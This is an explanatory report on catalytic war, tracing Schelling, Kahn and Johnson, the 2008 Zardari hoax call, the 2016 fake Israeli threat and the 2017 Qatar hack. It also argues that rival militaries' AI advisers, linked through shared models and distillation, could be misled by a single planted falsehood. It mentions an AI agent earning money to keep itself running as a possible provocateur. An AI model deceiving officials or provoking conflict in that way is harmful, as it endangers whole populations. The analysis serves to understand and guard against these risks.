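# Third-party provocation of rival states through weaknesses shared by their AI advisers

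## Catalytic war and the arrival of AI advisers

A catalytic war is a war between two rival states that a third party deliberately sets off. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances but is itself unchanged. The third party likewise means to stay out of the fighting. In this report, the rivals are A and B, and the third party is C. C might be a government, an armed group or a few people with the right access.

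Strategists took up the idea of catalytic war in the late 1950s, when they feared that a small or newly nuclear state would set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. In the simplest version, a third party, C, attacks A, and A blames B and retaliates against it. James Johnson revived the idea in 2021 in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, using a wider definition that includes simulated attacks, such as false alerts, and any act by which a third party draws rivals into war or worsens an existing confrontation. "Catalytic escalation" is a useful name for this wider class, since much of what C might achieve falls short of war. In a double-sided provocation, C targets both rivals at once so that each blames or fears the other. Johnson described such an attack in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*,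 published by the Modern War Institute.

Armed forces have since begun to consult AI advisers, which are language-model systems that help officials and analysts interpret evidence or weigh options. Many of these systems are derived from the same earlier models. If A's and B's advisers have the same blind spots as a result, C might need only one deception instead of the two it needed before.

### Schelling's diagnosis

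The Harvard economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic short analysis of how a trick could lead to war, *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960). The meteors are harmless objects that a radar operator might mistake for missiles, and the mischief includes acts by third parties. Schelling complained that novelists had given fuller accounts of accidental war than analysts had. He thought it was easy to imagine an accident but much harder to trace how it would lead to war. He wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." In his view, a false alarm or a planted bomb can lead to war only by prompting someone to make such a decision.

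What would make a leader decide for war on the strength of an ambiguous event? Schelling listed what such a leader weighs: the losses in a war he starts, the greater losses in a war the enemy starts while he hesitates, and the likelihood that the enemy will attack at all. Schelling wrote no formula, but the comparison is simple enough to put in symbols. Let F be A's loss if A strikes first, S its loss if B strikes first, and p the probability, in the mind of A's leader, that B will strike if A waits. If waiting costs nothing when B stays quiet, striking first looks like the smaller expected loss when

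F < p × S, or in other words p > F / S.

With invented figures of 60 for F and 100 for S, A's leader would have to think an attack more than 60% likely before striking first seemed prudent. If A's forces could ride out a surprise attack, so that S was only 63, the threshold would rise to about 95%. To provoke a war, C has to push p over the threshold, but it does not have to make A want a war. The threshold is low only where striking first brings a large advantage. Schelling observed that a country can wait for better evidence where an hour's delay does it no harm.

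B's leader is making the same calculation about A, and each knows that the other is making it. Evidence that frightens A therefore gives B a reason to expect an attack from A. B's alarm then gives A more to fear. Schelling described an urge to preempt the other side's preemption that has no natural stopping point. A one-sided provocation alarms one rival and relies on this loop to alarm the other, while a double-sided one would start the loop by alarming both directly.

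Schelling also distinguished a system prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war. He wrote that keeping some American bombers permanently in the air might well cause more accidents but could make war less likely, because a country whose bombers are safe from surprise attack need not react in a hurry. His remedies, chiefly forces that can survive a first strike and ways for rivals to reassure each other, follow from this reasoning. The same distinction applies to AI advisers. One that often errs may do little harm if its readers have time to check its advice, while a much better one could be dangerous if they have only minutes to act.

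### Kahn, Rowen and the doubters

Herman Kahn, the founder of the Hudson Institute, listed "Catalytic and Anonymous War" among the problems that the spread of nuclear weapons would bring. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn (1962) imagined a nation that loses two cities to missiles from submarines. Several countries own such submarines, and presumably nobody can tell which one fired. The danger is greater when there is an obvious suspect, because a third power can then attack with less risk of being suspected itself. Kahn added that once bombs fit into suitcases, private groups could foment a war between two nations.

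Kahn also described how a large power that wanted an excuse to disarm a small one might fake a missile launch by the small power and then punish it, with general approval. The large power wants a pretext for its own attack, so it is not a catalyst, but forgery would work just as well for one. Kahn thought the world might have thirty or forty years before the system reached its breaking point.

More than sixty years have passed without a catalytic nuclear war, and by the 1980s the danger seemed remote to many specialists. Henry Rowen discussed it in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), the report of a Harvard project on avoiding nuclear war. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Rowen did not rate highly the chance that a quarrel involving a third country, or a terrorist plot, would draw the superpowers into a nuclear war. He saw a clear common interest between them, since both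 knew they would be the victims. In the same volume, Richard Betts doubted that a collective body would ever coolly decide that war was certain and that it should strike first. Each superpower had missiles on land, in the air and under the sea, so striking first would still risk national suicide, which means, in the terms used above, that F was nearly as large as S.

There was also doubt that a small nuclear power would risk starting a war between the superpowers. It would have to hide its role permanently, since discovery would almost guarantee its destruction, and no likely gain was worth that risk. Johnson, who reports this objection, adds that better early-warning systems, better communication and tacit cooperation between Washington and Moscow further reduced the opportunity for catalytic war.

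These are good arguments, but some have weakened more than others. The argument from discovery depends on the catalyst having territory to bomb and using a weapon that leaves traces. It also depends on successful attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack or planted a falsehood. A terrorist group might not care about being found, and C may no longer need a bomb if forged information is enough. Rowen's argument has weakened much less. Two rivals who would both lose a war still have good reason to stop and check, however easy forgery becomes. Betts's point about survivable forces holds for any pair of states that have them, but less well for a pair whose forces are few and exposed.

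### How a language model gets its ancestry

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set mainly through pretraining. They run the model over an enormous body of text, have it assign a probability to every possible next word fragment, and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. After trillions of fragments, the model can summarise a report or answer a question, but it has also picked up habits and gaps from its training text. Its output is, in a phrase from Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, "convincing but not always correct".

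Pretraining is expensive, so most organisations start from a model that someone else has pretrained. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on selected material, such as military questions with good answers. It adjusts the existing weights but preserves most of what the model learned in pretraining. Outsiders can freely fine-tune a model with open weights, because anyone may download the weights, change them and run the result on private machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send in questions and get back answers.

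Distillation gets around part of that restriction. A developer collects thousands or millions of answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar ones, without ever seeing the teacher's weights.

When a user asks a question, a retrieval system searches a collection of documents or the live web and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, without changing the model's weights. Two advisers that search the same collection may therefore retrieve the same false document even if their models are unrelated.

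A model's lineage is the weights, training data and teacher models its developers used to make it. Two rivals' advisers could be related in several ways, as this invented family of models shows.

```
Public text from the web
│
├── Model P (open weights)
│     ├── A fine-tunes it  →  A's first adviser
│     └── B fine-tunes it  →  B's first adviser
│
├── Model Q (closed, made in A)
│     ├── A fine-tunes it  →  A's second adviser
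│     └── its answers go into the training of Model R
│
└── Model R (made in B)
      └── B fine-tunes it  →  B's second adviser
```

The two advisers fine-tuned from Model P have nearly the same weights. Q and R are less closely related, since one learned partly from the other but also from other sources. All four are somewhat related through the public web, which nearly every developer uses for training data. These connections don't prove a shared vulnerability, which is a weakness that makes two advisers misread the same material in the same way, because related models can still differ in the relevant respect. They are a reason to look for such a weakness, but only experiments can show how often it occurs.

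### What is known of the real family tree

There is more public evidence about the United States and China than about any other pair. The closest known case to the two having AI advisers built from the same model came to light in November 2024, when the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a Chinese paper by six researchers from three institutions. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights that the American company Meta had released openly, into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. They wanted it to process intelligence and support operational decisions, and hoped later to try it in strategic planning and command.

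The researchers did not say whether ChatBIT had been put into service, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do. The team had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of fragments used in ordinary training. Pineau meant this as a reason to doubt that the Chinese team had achieved much, but adding so little data also means that the model remains very largely Meta's.

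Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it has few ways to enforce these terms. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that users can modify an open model for other purposes once it is released, whatever its licence prohibits.

Chinese military interest has since shifted towards Chinese models. The security company Recorded Future judged in its 2025 report *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work. By October 2025, domestic models dominated the public tenders. A Reuters investigation published in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders indicating the use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use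 in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported a higher count, with dozens of procurement documents in six months. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, among others.

Distillation complicates what would otherwise look like a clean split between two national families. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek had drawn training data from four versions of Anthropic's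 Claude, two of Google's Gemini, five of OpenAI's ChatGPT and one of xAI's Grok, and that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Alibaba is accused of using Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen.

The accusers are a party to the rivalry, and a spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the charges as an attack on China's AI development. The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Distillation is ordinary practice in the industry, so the dispute is mostly about scale and permission. Whether the student's developer had permission does not affect the student model's ancestry.

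The US military has quickly changed which AI models it uses. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, began with Gemini. It added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, Vincent reported, and all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified material. The classified systems had relied on Claude until the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, the military's data and targeting system from Palantir, now use ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said relying solely on one model had been a mistake, though his concern was that a single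 supplier might fall behind its competitors.

Together, these reports suggest that the two militaries' AI advisers may be linked through their training. US forces consult ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and the PLA has sought tools built on DeepSeek's models. If the advisory is right, DeepSeek trained some of its models on answers from all three American model families. But nobody has publicly traced how the models behind a working military adviser on either side were trained. The version of DeepSeek that a PLA contractor installs may predate the distillation or have been little affected by it. Any use of Claude's answers to train Chinese models also matters less now that US forces are giving Claude up.

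Much of the rest is secret. China's defence ministry and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions, and a tender for a product does not confirm that the military unit uses it. The Pentagon names its suppliers, but outsiders do not know which documents the classified models retrieve, how far the military versions differ from the commercial ones, or whether anyone in the offices that would handle a nuclear alert consults the models.

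There are also solid reasons to expect the American and Chinese lineages to remain separate. Distillation trains a model on another model's answers without copying its weights, so a Chinese model distilled from an American one still has its own pretraining. Each military can fine-tune on records that the other has never seen. American users can now put the same question to models from three companies, and a deception that works on one model may fail on another. The overlap documented so far between American and Chinese advisers comes from distillation. If two smaller states fine-tuned the same open model, their advisers would be much more closely related.

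### The argument in five steps

For C to provoke both rivals through their advisers, five things have to hold.

1. C gains from a clash between A and B and expects to stay hidden.
2. C can put false material before both advisers. It may be a forgery that would deceive a person too, or something built to exploit the way a model processes text or images.
3. The same material misleads both advisers because they share a lineage.
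4. The errors make each side fear the other. This is harder than it sounds. If both advisers wrongly conclude that A is about to attack, B takes fright, but A's leaders know their own plans.
5. Leaders on at least one side act before anyone finds the error.

The hidden catalyst and the hurried leader come from Kahn and Schelling. The role of AI advisers between the two is new, and the evidence for it is patchy. No published study appears to have tested the whole chain. The reports on Llama and on distillation bear on whether the advisers share a common lineage, but they don't establish whether the advisers inherit the same errors from it.

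Every step has to hold, so doubts about the steps multiply. If each step had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would succeed about once in 32 attempts. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows how an argument can sound persuasive at each step and still describe something unlikely. Even if the step that relies on the shared lineage failed, A and B would not be safe, because C could still prepare a separate deception for each, as it could have done in 1960. The shared lineage adds to the danger only to the extent that it makes deceiving both states easier, more reliable or harder to detect than using two separate deceptions.

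## Kinds of catalytic provocation, tested on real cases

Writers on strategy use "catalytic" in more than one sense, and a catalyst's provocation can look like an accident, a misunderstanding or an ordinary trick. One feature separates each kind from the others.

| Kind | Deciding feature |
|---|---|
| Catalytic escalation | An outsider deliberately sets two rivals against each other |
| Accidental war | Nobody in authority intended the act that set it off |
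| Inadvertent escalation | One rival intends the act but not the alarm it causes |
| False flag | The actor disguises its act as someone else's, for whatever purpose |
| Bait and bleed | The outsider wants a long war that exhausts both rivals |
| Catalytic nuclear posture | A weak state uses its own arsenal to make a patron step in |

Herbert Lin, in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012), distinguishes several kinds of escalation. In accidental escalation, a weapon hits the wrong target or a unit acts without authority. In inadvertent escalation, A takes a step it considers mild but B considers grave, perhaps because A did not know B's threshold. In Lin's simple example of catalytic escalation, C attacks A, A blames B and retaliates, and B sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), define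 accidental and inadvertent escalation in much the same way, and they knew of no war that had begun by accident. Even in such a war, only the trigger would be accidental, since on Schelling's account somebody would still have to decide to fight.

An article in War on the Rocks groups accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation together as "unintentional". In the catalytic case, the rivals A and B don't want a war, but the third party C does. Engineers can repair a faulty sensor after an accident, and rivals can tell each other where their red lines are after an inadvertent escalation, but a catalyst who fails can study the failure and try again.

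Two AI advisers could also escalate a crisis by reacting to each other, without any catalyst. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, describes a fictional example in the Taiwan Strait. A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel at 06:30. The American system soon interprets Chinese military activity as a major threat and recommends a show of force, so the White House sends a bomber over the strait. The Chinese system detects a surge in American military communications, warns that the United States may strike first and advises Beijing to attack before it does. By 07:55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. Bots, forged videos and false-flag operations add to the confusion, but Johnson does not say who is behind them, and each adviser reacts mainly to the other side's real moves. The story is therefore closer to inadvertent than to catalytic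 escalation.

A false flag is a method that a catalyst can use, but so can others, such as the large power in Kahn's example of a faked missile launch. A catalyst may also act without disguise. In 1791 Catherine the Great told her secretary that she was trying to get Austria and Prussia involved in the affairs of revolutionary France, which would keep them busy and out of her way. John Mearsheimer, an American theorist of international relations, cited her in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) as an example of what he called "bait and bleed", in which a state draws its rivals into a long war of attrition while keeping its own strength intact. A catalyst might have this purpose, but a C that wanted only a border clash or a breakdown in talks would not need a long war.

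The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in almost the reverse sense. He applies it to a regional power with a few nuclear weapons that uses them to get a superpower, usually the United States, to intervene on its behalf (Dizikes, 2014, *The varieties of nuclear strategy*). His examples are Israel in the 1970s and Pakistan in the late 1980s, and Arms Control Wonk (2015) adds South Africa, also from Narang's book. Such a state is itself a party to the quarrel, and it wants its patron to notice the danger and often to calm things down.

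The two senses are easy to mix up because writers still use the word for both. In August 2025 the Observer Research Foundation (2025), an Indian think tank, described nuclear threats by Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, as a catalytic posture, arguing that he meant to bring in the United States to restrain India. According to Narang, Pakistan gave up that posture after its 1998 nuclear tests and began threatening to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons instead.

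### Whom C deceives, and how

In a one-sided provocation, B may never see a forged document, only A's real troops or missiles. In a double-sided one, C depends less on a violent reaction from A, because two frightened states that merely raise their alert levels will each see the other doing so. But C also leaves two trails for investigators to follow, which A and B can compare if they are still talking.

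C can try to start a crisis between states at peace or worsen one already under way. Mearsheimer had a separate name, "bloodletting", for prolonging a war that the rivals began themselves. Worsening a crisis is usually easier because the suspicion already exists. Lin pointed out that a government that suspects a familiar enemy of a cyberattack will easily find evidence that seems to confirm it. If the enemy is technically advanced, the government may even see a lack of traces of the attacker as a sign of the enemy's skill. But a crisis also brings in outsiders who want to calm it, and some of them can talk to both sides.

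C can also attack a machine or a belief. Horowitz and colleagues imagined an attack on a machine by a third party that sees tension rising between two of its nuclear-armed adversaries and hopes to turn them against each other. If A and B were already fighting a limited conventional war, C might hack one of A's autonomous weapons and aim it at bases or command systems that A had so far not attacked. Heavy fighting would help to hide C and would leave B very little time to work out who ordered the strike. In the worst case, which they thought less likely, C would take over a nuclear-armed aircraft or vessel with no crew on board to disable it.

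The attack is real, so C does not have to persuade B that it happened. B is wrong only about who intended it. A knows that it gave no such order and can say so, though B may not believe A. Under the distinctions above, this case is a one-sided provocation that worsens an existing war. It is also very different from anything C could do through an AI adviser, because a hacked weapon does damage by itself, while a deceived adviser produces a mistaken report that has no effect until someone reads and believes it.

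The second half of that process has a Soviet precedent. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program that compared American and Soviet strength and was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that fitted what the leadership already feared. The program's assessments then reinforced those fears, and this loop contributed to the Soviet war scare of the early 1980s. No third party was involved, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Still, the officers distorted the program's advice through the information they supplied, without changing its code.

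### Johnson's case for reviving the idea

Johnson answered the doubters in 2021 by arguing that digital deception is fast becoming an easier and more plausible way to start a catalytic war than acquiring a bomb or building a crude radioactive device.

Johnson's argument, as he summarised it for the Modern War Institute, depends as much on psychology as on technology. Officers who receive more data than they can check fall back on quick, intuitive judgements. Those who trust an automated system may miss its mistakes, a failing known as automation bias. In a crisis, people tend to see what they already expect, so they may accept a fake that anyone could have exposed in a few minutes. Information overload, automation and disinformation can each make the others worse. Johnson thought the danger greatest when leaders are not behaving rationally. This matters because a leader who calmly weighs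 striking against waiting, as Schelling's does, would be harder to rush into an attack.

Johnson's examples of forgery include a fake text message about toxic fumes from a chemical explosion, sent to people in a Louisiana parish in 2014, and a false video on Russian social media in 2017 that purported to show an American bomber dropping a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. These examples are good evidence that forgery is easy, but no government took military action in either case. Johnson also accepted that an attack on early-warning satellites or radars was probably beyond the less skilled groups, though he expected AI to make such attacks easier.

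He also relied heavily on the difficulty of attribution in cyberspace, about which Lin had been less pessimistic. Lin distinguished technical attribution, which uses only the clues left by the operation itself, from a wider inquiry that adds intelligence from other sources. To make attribution virtually impossible, an intruder would need an unfamiliar technique, flawless execution, complete secrecy, an unknown motive and a victim in too much of a hurry to investigate, and these conditions rarely occur together. But a catalyst would most want to create that hurry, and a leader who has an hour to decide cannot wait three weeks for an inquiry to identify C.

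Johnson illustrated the argument with three fictional scenarios. A, B and C keep their usual roles here, though he sometimes assigned the letters differently.

In the false-flag cyber operation, C deceives both states, perhaps by manipulating data or flooding social media, and each believes the other is responsible. A thinks an attack is coming and strikes first. B regards the strike as unprovoked aggression. This is the only one of the three scenarios in which both states are deceived, and Johnson does not explain how a single operation would leave false evidence against each of them.

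In the scenario with false reports of missile movements, tension is already high. C spreads fake satellite images and location data that appear to show A moving its road-mobile nuclear missile launchers. B cannot tell whether the reports are true and, under pressure from its own commanders, strikes first. C has deceived only B, since A knows where its launchers are. Johnson added that this might end well if someone detected the forgery in time or if A reassured B through a private channel.

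In the third scenario, C hires hackers to make a deepfake, a realistic video forged with AI, of A's senior commanders plotting a first strike on B. The hackers leak it into the AI-assisted systems that B uses to gather and analyse intelligence. B attacks, and A escalates because it fears losing its leadership in the next strike. A is responding to a real attack and only B has been deceived, so this scenario is also one-sided. It is the only scenario in which the false material passes through an AI system that interprets intelligence.

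So the scenario with two deceived rivals has no AI adviser, and the one with something like an AI adviser has only one deceived rival. Johnson did not combine them, but he did pursue the general idea. According to a review from the Arms Control Association, his later book considers how states without nuclear weapons and non-state groups might use AI to provoke nuclear powers into fighting each other.

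### The hoax call to Pakistan's president, 2008

A man telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, on the evening of 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began an attack on Mumbai that killed 171 people. The caller said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved at once against the people behind the attack. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story in early December, reported that Zardari's staff had put the call through without the usual checks. They should have taken down the number and message, consulted the foreign ministry and then rung back.

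Many in the president's office thought India was preparing for war. The air force went to its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. The prime minister hurried back to the capital, and a security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. In a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL, a diplomat with knowledge of the calls confirmed the newspaper's account.

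Pakistani officials also called Washington. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, phoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he told her he had made no such call. The alarm had largely passed by late Saturday, about 24 hours after it began, though Rice still travelled to both capitals the following week.

The two governments then argued over where the call had come from. Pakistan's information minister said it came from a verified number at India's foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). Mukherjee called it a hoax, and The Financial Express' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008) reports that he accused Pakistan of leaking the story. American diplomatic cables described in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* show that an Indian official mistakenly told the Americans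 on 1 December that Mukherjee had rung Zardari, then corrected herself two days later. The US ambassador concluded that Mukherjee had not made the call, and suspected that the official had drawn the wrong conclusion from notes Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang.

A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that Pakistani investigators had identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in Pakistan over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. He had used a hidden mobile phone with a British SIM card. Before ringing Zardari, he had rung Mukherjee's office claiming to be Zardari. The Indian staff started to verify this and told him that the minister would call back. The investigators believed that the call from the Indian ministry's number was India checking the caller's identity, which would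 explain why Pakistan had traced a real call to Delhi.

If the investigators were right, Sheikh tried to provoke both India and Pakistan. He had one lie for Delhi and another for Islamabad, and only the one for Islamabad worked. He also tried to reach Rice, but her staff blocked him. The investigators said he wanted to raise tension between the two countries. That intent, the existing crisis and the choice of a target on each side make the case fit the definition of catalytic escalation better than most.

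The identification is open to doubt. It comes from unnamed investigators cited by Dawn, which placed Sheikh in a Hyderabad jail, while The Hindu placed him in Karachi. The investigators claimed that Sheikh had also got through to the army chief, but Pakistan's military spokesman did not believe this. It is also unclear whether Sheikh acted alone or for Lashkar-e-Taiba, the militant group India blamed for the Mumbai attack.

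### The invented Israeli threat, 2016

On 20 December 2016 the website AWD News published a story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent ground troops to Syria, according to Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad*. The forgery was poor. Dunya News' *Khawaja Asif makes nuclear threat against Israel* pointed out that the story attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had resigned as defence minister in May.

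Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it anyway. On 23 December he wrote on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied there the next day that Yaalon had never said any such thing. Asif deleted his message and the two governments resolved the matter, according to NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences*.

An analyst at the security company FireEye later said that AWD News belonged to an Iranian influence operation the company had uncovered, according to The Express Tribune's *Iranian fake news website provoked Khawaja Asif to threaten Israel*. Reuters connected more than 70 sites to a Tehran-based online agency in *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world*, but could not determine whether the Iranian government was behind them. Asif learned of the Iranian connection only when Reuters contacted him, and he called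 the affair "a learning experience".

Johnson opened his Modern War Institute article with this episode, but it is weaker evidence for catalytic escalation than it looks. Iran had reasons to want Pakistan and Israel at odds, but AWD News published in English, French, Spanish and German and drew about 12,000 visitors a month. Whoever ran the site may simply have wanted to discredit Israel with any reader, without expecting a Pakistani minister to be one. In that case the story was propaganda, and the nuclear warning was a side effect. Whatever the aim, the story could deceive only one of the two states, because Israel's defence ministry knew what its minister had said.

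### The hacking of Qatar's news agency, 2017

Early on 24 May 2017, Qatar's state news agency published remarks in which the country's ruler, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, appeared to praise Hamas and call Iran an "Islamic power". Within 45 minutes, Qatar sent alerts saying the remarks were false, but Saudi state broadcasters went on repeating them. In early June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar and began a trade boycott. They also ordered Qatari citizens to leave and closed their borders to all traffic with Qatar. The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, describes these events. The boycott lasted until January 2021, when the four states agreed at a summit in Al-Ula, Saudi Arabia, to restore ties.

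The Saudi-owned broadcaster Al Arabiya argued that there had been no hack, because intruders would have struggled to seize the agency's website and several of its social media accounts at the same moment. Al-Bab's *Qatar's hacking claim* (2017) suggests a simpler explanation, that the agency's social media staff kept posting whatever appeared on the website until somebody noticed. The Express Tribune reported that American agencies were convinced the hack was real before they knew who had done it, and that some officials suspected Russian hackers, an accusation Moscow rejected. Swarajya's *Qatar crisis* relays a Guardian report that freelance hackers might have been working for another state or a private client.

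In July, US intelligence officials told the Washington Post that senior members of the Emirati government had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the hack. They did not know whether the Emirates had carried out the hack itself or hired someone to do it, or whether other governments had taken part. DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017) reported that the Emirati foreign affairs minister, Anwar Gargash, said the story was untrue. *Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office, says that traffic from the Emirates to the agency's website jumped in the hour before the hack. Qatar is a party to the dispute, so this claim needs independent support. Turkish police later arrested five suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *Qatar news agency hack*.

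The kind of provocation depends on who did it. If the Emirates forged the remarks to justify a boycott they then joined, the hack was a false flag used as a pretext, much like the faked missile launch in Kahn's example. If they also meant to deceive Saudi Arabia into joining them, they were partly catalysts, though they took part in the boycott themselves. If an outsider paid for the hack to split the Gulf states, it was a successful catalytic provocation. It would still have been one-sided, since Qatar knew the remarks were false.

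The forgery may not have deceived any government. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain had already fallen out with Qatar in 2013 over its support for their political opponents and the Muslim Brotherhood. Saudi outlets kept broadcasting the remarks after Qatar denied them, which suggests that the remarks were useful whether or not anyone in authority believed them. This forgery was the mildest of the three and contained no threat of attack, but its consequences lasted by far the longest.

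### What none of the cases had

Each of these forgeries attributed a false statement to one side's leader. A forged statement can deceive almost anyone except the government that supposedly made it. Mukherjee knew he had not called Zardari, so Sheikh needed a second lie to deceive Delhi, in which he posed as Zardari instead.

The three cases cannot show how often catalysts succeed. We know about them because someone exposed the forgery, and an unexposed provocation would look like an ordinary quarrel between two states.

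The falsehoods also reached people by separate, ordinary routes. Zardari heard a voice on the telephone, Asif came across a story on a website, and Gulf audiences saw the Qatari ruler's supposed remarks on television. None of the three cases involved a falsehood that misled both rivals or reached them through a tool they shared.

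## Who would gain from provoking both rivals

Omar Saeed Sheikh, whom Pakistani investigators blamed for the hoax calls of 2008, was already in prison and had little left to lose. Most actors able to deceive two governments have far more at stake. For the first step of the argument to hold, one of them must expect to gain from a clash between A and B and to escape the blame. The nuclear-weapons analyst Ankit Panda notes in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026) that most of the literature casts C as a small nuclear power, an ally of a nuclear power or a terrorist organisation. Panda adds another candidate, an AI agent that earns the money to keep itself running.

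### States, allies and militants

A weaker state with both A and B as rivals might want them to spend their attention and weapons on each other, as Catherine the Great wanted Austria and Prussia to busy themselves with France. It might also have a narrower aim, such as delaying an invasion that A is preparing. A state has spies, hackers and people who have spent years studying how officials in both countries work. But if A and B discovered the trick, they would have a common enemy whose capital and ports they could bomb. Even if they never discovered it, a nuclear war nearby would harm the state through fallout and the collapse of trade. The state would usually gain more from years of hostility between its rivals than from a war.

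An ally of A wants protection. As Panda points out, it may gain from a crisis that pulls A, its nuclear-armed patron, into a wider dispute on its side. If the ally already shares intelligence with A, it can pass on a false report through a channel that A trusts. But the ally may be closer to B than A is, so a war would probably reach it first, and it could lose the alliance if A discovered the deception. It also has little reason to provoke both sides, because it would like A to stand firm and B to back down, and evidence that frightened B into arming would undermine that aim.

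An ally can also drag its patron into a fight without deceiving anyone. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists alliance entrapment among the ways a smaller war could grow into one between great powers. It names the South China Sea and the conflict between India and Pakistan as current danger spots.

A non-state group can benefit from a mobilisation alone. After the September 2001 attacks, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, sent troops to the Afghan border and tried to suppress militants at home. That December, gunmen attacked the Indian Parliament, India mobilised for war, and Musharraf moved his troops to the Indian border. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, attribute the attack to militants sponsored by the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence agency. They argue that such attacks seem designed to inflame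 the conflict, partly because doing so takes pressure off extremists whom the ISI supports.

Such a group has no capital to bomb, though its sponsors and the people it lives among do. Its weakness is a lack of skill, but armed groups can pick up a technology quickly. Kempkey and colleagues give the example of Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. They also think AI is likely to help terrorists plan more attacks and succeed more often. Deceiving the advisers of two armed forces is still much harder than flying a drone. The Nautilus Institute has studied how non-state terrorism might tip the states of Northeast Asia into nuclear war. It describes a malevolent third party using a nuclear attack to do this, which would be even harder than deceiving the advisers.

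### A provocateur whom everyone can see

Theorists were studying third-party provocation by 1962, when Donald Kobe published *A theory of catalytic war* in The Journal of Conflict Resolution. Fifty years later, the economists Baliga and Sjöström modelled how a third party who can only talk could make two countries more aggressive.

In their model, the leaders of A and B choose at the same time between a hawkish action, such as mobilising or sending troops, and a dovish one. These are the payoffs to A's leader, and those to B's leader have the same form.

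| | B is hawkish | B is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| **A is hawkish** | −c | μ − c |
| **A is dovish** | −d | 0 |

Here c is the leader's own cost of being hawkish, which the other leader does not know. The gain from being aggressive against a peaceful opponent is μ, and d is the loss from being peaceful when the opponent attacks. If A's leader thinks B will be hawkish with probability p, being hawkish is better by

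μ − c + (d − μ) × p.

When d is larger than μ, a higher p makes the hawkish action more attractive. As in Schelling's loop, each leader arms for fear that the other will. Leaders with a very low c are hawkish and leaders with a very high c are dovish, whatever they expect the other to do. Those in between choose the action they expect from the other.

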